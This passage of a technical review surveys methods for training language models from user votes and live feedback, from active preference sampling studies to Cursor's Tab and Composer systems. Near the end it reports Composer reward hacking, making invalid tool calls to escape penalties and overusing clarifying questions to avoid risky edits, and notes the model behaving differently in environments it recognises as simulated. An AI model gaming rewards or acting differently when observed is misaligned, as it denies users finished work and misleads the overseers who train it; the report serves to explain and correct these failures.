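Liu and colleagues also ran two earlier methods in the same system, neither of which uses an ensemble. XPO adds optimism to the DPO loss. APL, from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) by Muldrew and colleagues, selects pairs by the difference between the rewards that DPO implies for the two answers. The original experiments with both methods updated the model only a few times, with a large batch of comparisons each time, whereas Liu and colleagues updated it after every 128 samples.

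The table compares each method with passive sampling. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chatbot, replaced the Skywork judge.

| Method | 1 billion parameters, Skywork judge | Larger models, Skywork judge | 1 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Slightly better at the end | Worse | Unstable at first, better at the end |
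| APL | Learned much faster | Advantage shrank, and was almost gone at 6.9 billion | Faster at first, then worse |

APL looked better than XPO with one judge and worse with the other, although nothing else about the task had changed. Liu and colleagues' own method came first with both judges, which is reassuring, but the order of the other methods clearly depends on the judge.

The Skywork judge always picks the answer with the higher score, however small the difference, while GPT-4o-mini's choice can vary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is higher by 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 votes to separate that rate from 50% by two standard errors. With the Skywork judge, one vote is enough to identify the higher-scoring answer. An experiment with such a judge makes close comparisons look far more useful than they would be with real people, which favours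 any method that often shows two similar answers.

Liu and colleagues ran XPO and APL with the settings that the original papers recommend, but roughly tuned one setting in their own method. The best weight for XPO's optimistic term, for example, may differ for a new task. There were also only three paired runs, and if two methods were equally good, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time. The tests are good evidence that XPO and APL don't reliably beat passive sampling when applied as published to a new problem, but weaker evidence about what either could do after careful tuning.

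Asghari and colleagues similarly report that the methods they tried for training the language model directly on votes, without a reward model, did better than offline training but much worse than their system with a reward model. They don't say whether these methods included XPO or APL.

### Double Thompson sampling against infomax

Before Liu and colleagues' experiment, Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared four rules for picking answers: passive sampling, Boltzmann sampling, infomax and double Thompson sampling. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset of people asking a chatbot for help. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate answers, and the rule picked two. A simulated judge based on the much larger Gemini Pro chose between them, and the reward models trained on the results after every batch of 32 choices.

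To test a rule, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, the judge compared the answer that the learned reward model scored highest with an ordinary answer from Gemini Nano. The researchers averaged the results over five runs.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed only about a tenth as many choices to reach the level that passive sampling reached after 30,000. Boltzmann sampling was the best rule that ignored uncertainty, but it was far behind double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest this may be because it kept collecting information that didn't help to find good answers.

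Every curve in this experiment eventually levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward models, which were small heads on a fixed language model. Adding heads helped only up to about 10 heads.

Dwaracherla and colleagues deliberately made their simulated judge inconsistent. When it judged the same pair twice, it gave the same verdict about 62% of the time on average. For a pair with exactly that rate of agreement, the judge would prefer the better answer about 75% of the time. They think one person would rarely give two different verdicts on the same pair, so they interpret the judge as a pool of people with different tastes. A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts learns what the pool likes on average.

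The result appears to contradict Liu and colleagues'. Both experiments ended by testing only what the system had learned. Double Thompson sampling did best on that test in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, but nearly the same rule came last of three in Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues had criticised the earlier work for evaluating a rule meant for serving users as if paid raters were judging.

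### Infomax at a larger scale

Asghari and colleagues reported the largest of these experiments in March 2026. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics, science and other common uses. They compared four ways of learning from the judgments of a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | Model that writes the answers | Model updates | Pair shown |
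|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | After all the choices are in | Random |
| Periodic | A recent version | Every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | The latest version | Every 64 choices | Random |
| Infomax | The latest version | Every 64 choices | Greatest disagreement, from 16 candidates and 100 heads |

The experiments tested each model against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. With infomax, the model needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. The periodic method would not yet have updated its model by then.

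This tenfold saving was measured between the first and last rows of the table, which differ in everything the table lists. The last two rows give the fair test of exploration, because both models update equally often. Infomax was ahead there too, so its way of choosing pairs did help, but by less than tenfold. The saving also depends on the affirmative nudge that keeps online training from collapsing, so someone who copied only the selection rule could not expect the same result.

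Asghari and colleagues also project a much larger saving. They expect a million choices with infomax to match a billion with offline training, a 1,000-fold gain. No one ran either experiment. They fitted the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants, and extended the curves.

The projection depends almost entirely on b, which governs how fast the remaining losses shrink. For a tenfold saving at 20,000 choices to become a 1,000-fold saving at a million, b for infomax has to be about 2.2 times its value for offline training. If it were only 1.5 times as large, a million choices with infomax would match about 70 million with offline training, a 70-fold saving. Small errors in curves that stop at 200,000 choices could easily produce a difference of that size in b.

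The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising toward 100%, but Dwaracherla and colleagues' curves all levelled off. The real saving would be larger than projected if the offline curve levelled off first, and smaller if the infomax curve did. The offline run would have to be 5,000 times as long as any Asghari and colleagues carried out, so the 1,000-fold figure is best treated as a guess about how the trend would continue.

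### Why infomax did badly in one study and became the chosen method in another

Dwaracherla, Asghari and Benjamin Van Roy worked on both Google DeepMind studies. In 2024 they found that double Thompson sampling was clearly better than infomax, but in 2026 they built their system around infomax. The later study shows that infomax beat random pairs in the new system, which the earlier study's results for the first part of training would also suggest. They didn't test double Thompson sampling in the later study, so it doesn't show that infomax had become the better rule.

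Still, the experiments differ in ways that could change which rule is best.

| | Dwaracherla and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the answers | Fixed | Improves | Improves |
| Candidates per prompt | 100 | 20 | 16 |
| Simulated judge | Random choices | Always picks the higher score | Random choices |
| Final test | Best of 100 answers, chosen by the reward model | The model's own answer | The model's own answer |
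| Better final result | Double Thompson sampling over infomax | Pure exploration over Thompson sampling for both answers | No comparison |

No one has isolated these differences in the three studies, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The fixed language model seems to matter most. A system that only has to find the best of 100 answers gains nothing from learning that the 60th best is better than the 70th. When votes also train the language model, even a vote between two mediocre answers can be useful. The model also writes better candidates over time, so the heads' disagreements are increasingly about good answers. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their language model learned and pure exploration overtook Thompson sampling. They also tried a version of Dwaracherla and colleagues' design with a fixed language model, and it stopped improving once its reward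 models had settled.

The comparison also depends on the final test. A search for the highest-scoring of 100 answers tends to pick out any that the reward model overrates. Double Thompson sampling corrects these mistakes because it shows the judge the highest-scoring answers. Infomax may never show the judge an answer that every head overrates by the same amount, because the heads agree on its score. In Asghari and colleagues' final test, the language model writes only one answer, so there is no search to favor overrated answers. Their training does use the highest-scoring answer, but from only 16.

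More candidates also make infomax more likely to pick strange answers. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are so odd that the heads disagree wildly about them. Two such answers are enough to fill both places, and the chance of finding at least two is 4% among 16 candidates and 60% among 100. With 100 candidates, infomax could use most of its votes to compare one odd answer with another.

Another difference is that Dwaracherla and colleagues' reward models train on only the latest 3,200 choices. Late in a run with infomax, most of those choices may concern obscure disagreements, and the reward models could gradually lose what they had learned about ordinary good answers. Under double Thompson sampling, the latest choices are always about the answers that look best.

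An experiment could test the first and third explanations by running both rules with a fixed and an improving language model, and with 16 and 100 candidates. Using a small model would keep the compute for these eight combinations manageable. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer whose language model keeps learning has reason to doubt that the 2024 ranking applies, but no good evidence for the opposite ranking.

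None of the rules can make up for answers that are missing from the candidates. In a test with questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Mehta and colleagues wanted the model to learn that a correct answer is better than a blank one, and a blank one better than a wrong one. Their method for choosing prompts and answers made models leave more blanks where they would have been wrong than uniform sampling did, but blanks were rare under both. Models left more blanks when they learned from a ready-made dataset. Mehta and colleagues explain that this dataset could include the preference for a blank over a wrong answer, whereas they had no direct control over the answers the model wrote for itself.

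### Who scored the answers shown

Of the language model experiments described here, only Liu and colleagues' comparison of three rules scored the answers shown during learning. Mehta and colleagues, Dwaracherla and colleagues, and Asghari and colleagues tested only the result of the learning. That is reasonable if paid raters will make the comparisons, but the developer of a live product also needs to know how good the answers are while the model is learning.

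We can partly work out how good the answers shown to the simulated users were in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, although this wasn't reported. Passive sampling and the baseline both use ordinary answers from Gemini Nano, so the answers passive sampling shows must have a win rate of about 50% throughout, however much the reward model learns. Double Thompson sampling shows answers that at least one head ranks first out of 100. The final test chooses answers in much the same way, so the win rate in the test should be a fair guide to the quality of the answers shown. Double Thompson sampling was therefore very probably better than passive sampling for the simulated users as well as for learning. The same reasoning doesn't work for infomax, whose pairs may have been very different from the answers in the test.

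Asghari and colleagues' win rates also don't measure the quality of the answers users would have seen during learning. At that stage, infomax picks the pair the heads disagree about most, from candidates that are more varied than the test answers. Their system could suit a product that shows such pairs to a small share of users and the ordinary answer to everyone else, but nobody can calculate a safe share without knowing how bad the pairs are.

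Verma and colleagues measured both regret and the final policy for their method of collecting feedback, which shows raters the best-looking answer and a promising alternative. They tested it on artificial reward functions, with 10 options to choose from in the main tests, and used no language model. The version with an upper confidence bound had the lowest average regret on all three functions and the best worst-case result on two of them. The same version did best on both measures because most of the alternatives picked at least one option at random or without regard to reward. A sensible rule can be better than such weak alternatives both for users and for learning. The two goals conflict only among rules that are already fairly good, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

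### What a simulated judge leaves out

In all three main experiments, the judge that supplies the votes also marks the final test. The win rate therefore measures how well the system has learned to produce answers that judge prefers. If the judge slightly prefers long answers, a more efficient method will learn to write them sooner and get a higher win rate, even though a person might find the answers worse. Mehta and colleagues reduce this problem by using GPT-4o-mini to supply the votes and the larger GPT-4o to mark the test, but both models come from OpenAI and may share the same biases.

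The judges imitate people well but imperfectly. Dwaracherla and colleagues' judge agreed with about 75% of the human choices in held-out test data. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because people disagree with each other. The rest is error, which is likely to be worst for the unusual answers that exploration is supposed to find, because the judge learned from few of them. When a simulated user rejects or loves such an answer, we have little reason to believe that a person would do the same.

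The two Google DeepMind judges also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the systems that learn from them assume the same model. Real users' preferences can be circular, as with the pizza toppings. If an ensemble were trained on such votes, its members could keep disagreeing or could agree on something false, and these experiments can't show which would happen.

A simulated judge always answers. If only one user in 20 answers a request to compare, collecting 20,000 choices means showing 400,000 comparisons. Users may also be less willing to choose between two bad answers. Suppose 10% of them respond to the good pair a and b from the four-answer example, and 5% to the poor pair c and d. The poor pair still gives about 2.6 times as much information per comparison shown as the good pair, instead of five times as much. For each vote on the poor pair, 20 people see two poor answers.

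Simulated judges also can't quit. If one in every 1,000 comparisons made a user stop using the product, those 400,000 comparisons would lose 400 users. The users who stayed would tend to be the ones who mind bad answers least, so later votes would come from an increasingly tolerant group. A rule like infomax, which shows more bad answers, would probably drive away more users and distort its own data more, but simulations leave out both effects.

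A simulated judge also never uses the answer. It only reads two programs and picks one, whereas a user may pick the neater program and later find that it doesn't run. Each experiment also treats every comparison as complete in itself, but in a conversation, a reply that looks worse, such as a clarifying question, may lead to a better result. Both Google DeepMind teams list longer conversations as future work.

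Finally, the simulated judge's tastes never change, whereas real people tire of a style and a product attracts new kinds of users. An ensemble that has settled on an answer explores very little, so it would be slow to detect such a change. Dwaracherla and colleagues discarded all but the latest 3,200 choices, which may have limited infomax's performance in their simulation but could help when users' tastes change.

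## Experiments on adapting to one user and choosing among models

A system can learn from votes without changing the shared language model. It can learn only which style one person likes, which of 40 ready-made answers to send, or which of eleven models should handle a prompt. Every user in the experiments below was simulated. When a simulated user's tastes are known and there are so few options, an experimenter can work out the best choice in every round and add up how far the system fell short of it while learning.

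### Learning one person's taste from a few votes

A chatbot knows nothing about a new user, and retraining a language model for each person would be slow and expensive. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, keep the language model frozen and train a small separate network to predict the reward of an answer for one user. That network then influences each token the language model writes. To answer a prompt, T-POP writes two answers side by side:

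1. At each position, the language model lists the 40 likeliest next tokens for each answer, and both answers choose from the combined list.
2. The first answer takes the token with the highest score, which is the language model's probability for that token plus the predicted reward of the text so far.
3. The second answer uses the same kind of score plus the bonus for uncertainty from Verma and colleagues' work on neural dueling bandits.
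4. The user picks an answer, and the small network retrains on all of that user's votes.

The retraining runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait for it. Once the user has voted enough, the system stops writing the second answer.

GPT-4o simulated a user with one of four preferences (creative, verbose, concise or uplifting) and chose the answer that fitted that preference better, ignoring general quality. Each run allowed 100 votes, and scores rose steeply over the first 20 and peaked after 40 to 60. Qu and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored the results with ArmoRM, a separate reward model. T-POP scored 14.7% higher on average than AMULET, the strongest alternative, which steers the model's choice of tokens without collecting votes. The lead was 28% with one model and almost zero with Llama 3.1.

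The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 and a user who likes concise answers.

| Method | Votes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0 | 0.39 |
| Prompting for the preferred style | 0 | 0.44 |
| AMULET | 0 | 0.67 |
| T-POP | 5 | 0.56 |
| T-POP | 10 | 0.63 |
| T-POP | 20 | 0.64 |
| T-POP | Up to 100 | 0.66 |

The choice of the second answer mattered a lot. When it was a random answer from the unmodified model, the system scored 0.51 after 20 votes, less than T-POP scored after five. Boltzmann sampling scored 0.57, compared with T-POP's 0.64. These results cover one taste on one dataset, but the difference is large for a user who may vote only a few times.

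Some of the gain seems to come from something other than learning the user's taste, though it isn't clear what. Qu and colleagues reversed some of the votes and found that the score barely moved when 37 of 100 were wrong, which they take as a sign of robustness. With 49 of 100 reversed, the votes contain almost no information about what the user likes, but the score was still 0.61. With 89 reversed, the system should have learned to be long-winded, yet it still scored 0.49, above the 0.45 it got with an untrained reward network.

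A user who wants short answers can also just say so. With GPT-4o as the judge, a prompted model's answers beat the unmodified model's at least 96% of the time, and T-POP's beat them 97% of the time. The gap was bigger with other judges. With DeepSeek-V3.2, T-POP's answers beat the unmodified model's 98% of the time, while the prompted model's did so only 73% of the time. Votes are probably most useful for tastes that people recognise but can't easily describe, and the four tastes in the main experiment are all easy to describe.

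The scores in the table are a fair guide to the quality of the first of the two answers a user would see, because the test uses the same rule to generate answers. They don't measure the second answer, where exploring lowers quality.

### Eliminating weak answers across several devices

*A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does account for the answer quality lost while the system learns. Its algorithm, MACO, is for someone who uses the same assistant on a phone, a tablet and a laptop, each of which receives only part of that person's feedback. Each device has its own fixed list of candidate answers, and each answer is described by a list of numbers. The user's reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights that are the same on every device. Unlike T-POP, MACO learns from a numeric reward for one answer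 at a time, so the user doesn't have to read two.

In each phase of MACO, every device shows all its remaining candidates equally often. A server then estimates the weights from all the devices' feedback, and each device drops the candidates whose estimated reward is too far below that of the device's best candidate. With four devices, the largest gap allowed is 0.5 in the first phase, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third. Each phase takes about four times as long as the one before, because detecting smaller differences takes more feedback.

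When the candidates reveal too little about some part of the user's taste, the server picks a key term, such as "humorous tone", and the device asks the user about it directly. This lets the system explore without sending a poor answer. However, the regret formula counts only the answers, so these questions add nothing to the total regret.

Dai and colleagues simulated each user with a preference vector and calculated the reward from that vector's similarity to the answer. The table gives the cumulative regret over 1,000 rounds per device on StyleEval, a dataset of answers in different styles, with text descriptions from a Google model.

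| Method | 4 devices | 16 devices |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB (upper confidence bounds, no questions) | 496 | 2,025 |
| ConUCB (also asks about key terms) | 238 | 960 |
| MACO | 39 | 153 |

With four devices, MACO lost about 0.01 per answer and ConUCB about 0.06. MACO's advantage was much smaller in some other tests, with a reported minimum of 8.29% over the best alternative.

It is less clear that sharing data between devices produced this advantage. Dai and colleagues prove that MACO's total regret grows at most like √(dMT), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the length of an answer's description, M is the number of devices and T is the number of rounds. If the devices learned separately, the bound would be M√(dT). Going from 4 devices to 16 doubles the bound for shared learning and quadruples the bound for separate learning. In the table, MACO's regret rises by a factor of 3.9, so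 the regret per device is almost as high with 15 others to learn from as with three. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits only the worst case, but MACO's lead in this test must come mostly from something other than a larger pool of data.

The guarantee also requires far more feedback than one person will give. With 40 candidates, four devices and 256-number descriptions, the published algorithm's formula sets the first phase at about 20,000 rounds per device. Dai and colleagues report fitting six phases into 5,000 rounds, so their simulations presumably used shorter phases than the proof requires. Even the 1,000-round test would take 4,000 ratings from someone with four devices.

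### Choosing which models answer

A company may have several language models with different prices and strengths. *Routing* means choosing which one answers each prompt. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats routing as a contextual dueling bandit in which the models are the options. The system sends the prompt to two models, the user picks the better answer, and the loss is the average regret of the two models.

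The selection rule, *Feel-Good Thompson sampling*, draws two plausible reward functions and, for each, uses the model with the highest predicted reward on the prompt. Compared with ordinary Thompson sampling, it is more likely to draw reward functions under which some model would have done much better than those used before, so it tends to draw higher rewards for models it has rarely tried.

The system needs a numerical description of each model to predict which prompts that model will answer well. Chiang and colleagues first tried descriptions built directly from a general-purpose OpenAI text encoder. Total regret kept rising at an almost constant rate, so the system was learning very little even though its selection rule has a theoretical guarantee. They then trained smaller encoders to separate different kinds of prompt and described each model by the kinds it handles well. With these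 descriptions, the same rule made fewer poor choices over time.

They tested this on RouterBench, a collection of more than 405,000 stored answers from eleven models on seven benchmarks. The simulated users voted according to the models' known performance. The best of the new descriptions led to lower cumulative regret than the OpenAI encoder, including when prompts from ARC, a benchmark the system had no data on, began to appear after the first 300 prompts.

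Price enters through the descriptions of the models. In some versions, a model's score on each benchmark is

performance − 0.05 × cost

and the system describes the model using only the benchmarks where this score is among the top three. The model Yi 34B has a performance of 0.743 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and a score of 0.727 after the deduction. Claude V2, an expensive model at the time, falls to −0.554 on a test of common sense called HellaSwag.

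However, the simulated votes and the regret were both based only on performance, so a router that always chose the most capable model would have had no regret, however much it spent. The low regret shows that the system learned to find good models, but not that it saved money. Collecting a vote also means paying for two answers. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead studies a router that gets feedback only on the model it chose.

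Chiang and colleagues ran their second test on MixInstruct, a set of 110,000 prompts with answers from eleven open models. They turned ChatGPT's existing comparisons of every pair of answers into rewards, giving a model 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, plus a bonus if it beat all the others. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21% of the prompts, so a router that always chose the same model would miss the best answer at least 79% of the time. Here too, the new descriptions led to lower regret than the OpenAI encoder did.

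### How long the votes have to pay off

A router serves everyone who uses the product, so one person's vote can improve answers for thousands of others. Because T-POP learns for one person, only better answers to that person later can make up for the poor ones it shows while learning.

The two-style example shows how much this changes the amount of exploring worth doing. Style A has a reward of 1, while B has a 40% chance of a reward of 2 and a 60% chance of 0. Each comparison of A with B loses 0.1 on average. Suppose the system makes a fixed number of comparisons, then always uses B if B won more than half of the votes and A otherwise. The table gives the number of comparisons that earns the most total reward.

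| Prompts in total | Best number of comparisons | Share of prompts | Chance of settling on the wrong style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 18% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 12% |
| 100 | 13 | 13% | 3.6% |
| 20,000 | 51 | 0.3% | 0.02% |

The last row could represent 1,000 users who send 20 prompts each. If the system learns about each user separately, it makes 5,000 comparisons and still settles on the wrong style for about 120 people. If it pools their votes, it makes 51 comparisons and is almost certain to choose the right style for everyone.

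Pooling votes only works if the users want the same thing. Suppose 40% love B and 60% can't stand it. Pooled votes will correctly show that A is the better choice for the group, and everyone gets a reward of 1. A system that uses five comparisons to learn each person's preference earns an average of 3.6 more reward per person over the 20 prompts, even after subtracting the reward lost to the comparisons. So it makes sense to learn each user's preferences separately on matters of taste, such as tone and length, and to pool votes on things that nearly everybody wants, such as code that runs.

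T-POP's scores give a rough idea of when to stop asking one person to compare answers. Suppose the second answer scores 0.05 less than the first, so that each comparison lowers the average score by 0.025 and ten comparisons lose 0.25. The first ten votes raised the score from about 0.45 to 0.63, which makes up for that loss within two later answers. The next ten raised it only to 0.64, so making up for their loss would take about 25 later answers, or about 100 if the second answer scored 0.2 less than the first.

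A new user may send three prompts or three thousand, so the system could collect only two or three comparisons at the start and save the rest for users who come back. Someone who has already returned several times is more likely to stay long enough to benefit.

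## What companies report from live products

A company with a live product can see in its logs some of the behaviour that simulations leave out. Cursor (which makes a code editor with built-in language models), Meta and OpenAI have all published accounts of how they learn from their users. The companies report their own figures, mostly without the raw data an outsider would need to check them, and companies are more likely to publish a method that worked than one that failed.

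### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day. Cursor gets acceptances and rejections of single suggestions rather than comparisons between two answers. Cursor also has to decide when to suggest nothing, because poor suggestions interrupt people's work.

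Cursor makes this decision part of the training. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward from showing the suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. In general, if an acceptance adds a to the reward and a rejection subtracts b, a suggestion is worth showing when p is above b / (a + b). Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would make the threshold 50%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

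Cursor trains the language model itself to avoid making bad suggestions, but a separate filter can also be used. Jain cites a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot, a competing product, scored each situation with a small statistical model and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The model used 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

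The training method, *policy gradient*, makes actions that earned a reward more likely and actions that lost reward less likely. Its formula is correct only for actions that the current version of the model took, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to collect this "on-policy" data. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time, though many don't lead to a suggestion.

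Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but reject far fewer. For example, if the old accept rate was 30%, programmers accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, and programmers would accept about 303 and reject 487.

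Hiding bad suggestions can't easily explain the whole improvement. Even if programmers would have rejected every hidden suggestion, the accept rate would have risen by only 1/0.79 − 1, or about 27%. The new model probably also makes some better suggestions, and programmers may pay more attention to suggestions when fewer are bad. Jain doesn't describe how Cursor compared the two models, so we can't separate these explanations.

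### Nothing shown, nothing learned

When Tab shows nothing, Cursor doesn't find out whether the programmer would have accepted the suggestion. In the simplified version, the reward is then 0, and the policy gradient multiplies each update by the reward, so the request doesn't change the model.

This makes wrongly withholding a suggestion much harder to correct than wrongly showing one. Suppose a certain situation comes up 1,000 times a day. If the model always shows a suggestion that programmers accept only 10% of the time, about 16 responses are enough to distinguish that rate from the 25% threshold by two standard errors. If the true accept rate is 40% but the model has learned to show the suggestion only once in 1,000 times, distinguishing 40% from 25% takes about 43 responses, or six weeks of data. If the model never shows the suggestion, it gets no responses that could correct the mistake.

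In Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992), a learner accepts or rejects each item in a series and finds out whether it was right only if it accepted, much as someone has to bite into an apple to find out if it is good. A greedy system likewise gets no feedback on options it has stopped trying, though it picks another option instead of doing nothing.

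A learner that gets feedback on only one side can make many more mistakes than one that always finds out the right answer, even when a perfect rule exists. With full feedback, a number called the *Littlestone dimension*, L, limits the learner's total mistakes, however long it runs. For one-sided feedback, *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves a bound that grows like √(L × T × log T) over T rounds, and for some problems no deterministic learner can do much better. With L = 10 and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are 10 and roughly 960 mistakes, ignoring constants. *Apple Tasting* (2024) extends the theory to problems where no rule is perfect, which are more like predicting what a programmer will accept.

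A system can deal with this by showing uncertain suggestions when their true accept rate might be high enough. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* shows that a simple statistical model can settle on a worse rule if it ignores the missing feedback, and proposes using an upper confidence bound to decide. With a 25% threshold, such a system would show a suggestion whose estimated accept rate is 20%, give or take 8 points, because the true rate could be 28%. It would stop showing the suggestion if the margin shrank to 3 points, because the upper bound would then be only 23%.

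Another option is to show a small random share of the suggestions that the model would normally withhold. If Cursor showed one in 1,000 of them, a programmer whose work led to 1,000 withheld suggestions in a day would see about one extra suggestion. Across millions of requests this would provide plenty of data, though still little about rare situations. Jain doesn't mention Cursor doing this. The model does act partly at random during training, which gives withheld suggestions some chance to appear, but that chance shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

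### How a higher accept rate can hide a loss

Mozannar and colleagues could measure what a filter would hide because they had records from before anyone applied it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, with about 169,000 suggestions. They start with the programmer's time. Under their assumptions, a suggestion should stay hidden if its chance of acceptance is below

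(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

If a suggestion appears instantly, takes 3 seconds to check and 8 to edit, and replaces code that would take 20 seconds to write by hand, the threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. If a longer suggestion takes 30 seconds to check and 40 to edit, and replaces 90 seconds of writing, the threshold is 30/(90 − 40), or 60%. So it makes sense for Cursor's real reward to depend on the suggestion's size.

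These times were hard to predict from the logs, so Mozannar and colleagues used only the predicted chance of acceptance. They then calculated which recorded suggestions a filter would have hidden. The table shows two of their results as counts per 1,000 suggestions, of which programmers accepted 225.

| | No filter | Mild filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions hidden | 0 | 253 | 529 |
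| Hidden suggestions the programmer would have accepted | 0 | 13 | 46 |
| Suggestions accepted | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| Accept rate | 22.5% | 28% | 38% |

Mozannar and colleagues give a higher accept rate for the strict filter, 45.6%, but expect it to be an overestimate. Their formula subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, whereas the filter hides 46 out of 225, or 20%. The strict filter therefore raises the accept rate by more than two-thirds, but programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they would have used, and a company that looked only at the accept rate would miss that loss.

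Once the filter is on, the company can no longer do this calculation, because the logs contain no responses to hidden suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that lets programmers see a hidden suggestion. This would recover some feedback, but only when programmers suspect they are missing something. Mozannar and colleagues also report that GitHub has since put a minimal version of their filter into Copilot.

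A system can also raise its accept rate by suggesting less code at a time, since the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole. To test this, Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and ranked the resulting versions with a model trained on acceptances. When the prompt already included some lines of the solution, the top-ranked version ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, so the bias could be smaller elsewhere. Tab's total number of acceptances has the same weakness, because it doesn't measure how much code each acceptance supplied.

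### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Most of its training happens before release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued training on a large body of data to improve the model's knowledge, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments. Simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Federico Cassano, who leads the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one.

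Training on real use avoids this difference. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle with four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards.
2. Training adjusts the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of software engineering tasks.
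4. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new version several times a day. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues report that the feedback is still noisy and that each update needs a large amount of it.

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5 among users of Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Replies also arrived 10.3% faster, which may itself have made some users less dissatisfied.

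Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or the number of users in each group. The improvements are small, but a product this large could still provide enough data to establish them. If 5% of replies originally led to a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would equal two standard errors with about 155,000 replies in each group.

Checking each update this way would be much harder. If the improvement came from 20 equal updates, each would reduce dissatisfied messages by only about 0.16%, and detecting that would take 400 times as many replies, or about 62 million in each group. This may be why the check before each release uses test suites, which can catch a version that has become clearly worse at programming but may miss a small change in how users experience it.

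### How Composer avoided bad scores

Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which Composer raised its reward without doing better work. This is usually called *reward hacking*.

The first involved *tool calls*, the commands that Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail, because it never received a negative reward for those examples. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A real attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call avoids any penalty by removing the example from the data. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

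In the other case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward on code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to discourage asking more of them. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. They say that the share of replies with edits would otherwise have fallen sharply.

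Tab's reward deliberately uses the same incentive. Showing nothing earns 0, so the model shows nothing when a suggestion would probably fail. This works for Tab because the programmer can keep typing. Someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug still has the bug after a broken tool call, so Composer's reward should penalize the broken call.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people use the product, because they notice when the work isn't done. They describe each attempted hack as a kind of bug report. But this protection works only if the reward reflects users' dissatisfaction. In the tool-call case, Cursor was discarding the examples that would have shown the problem. The clarifying questions were caught by monitoring how often Composer edited code, a measure someone had to decide was worth watching.

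### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

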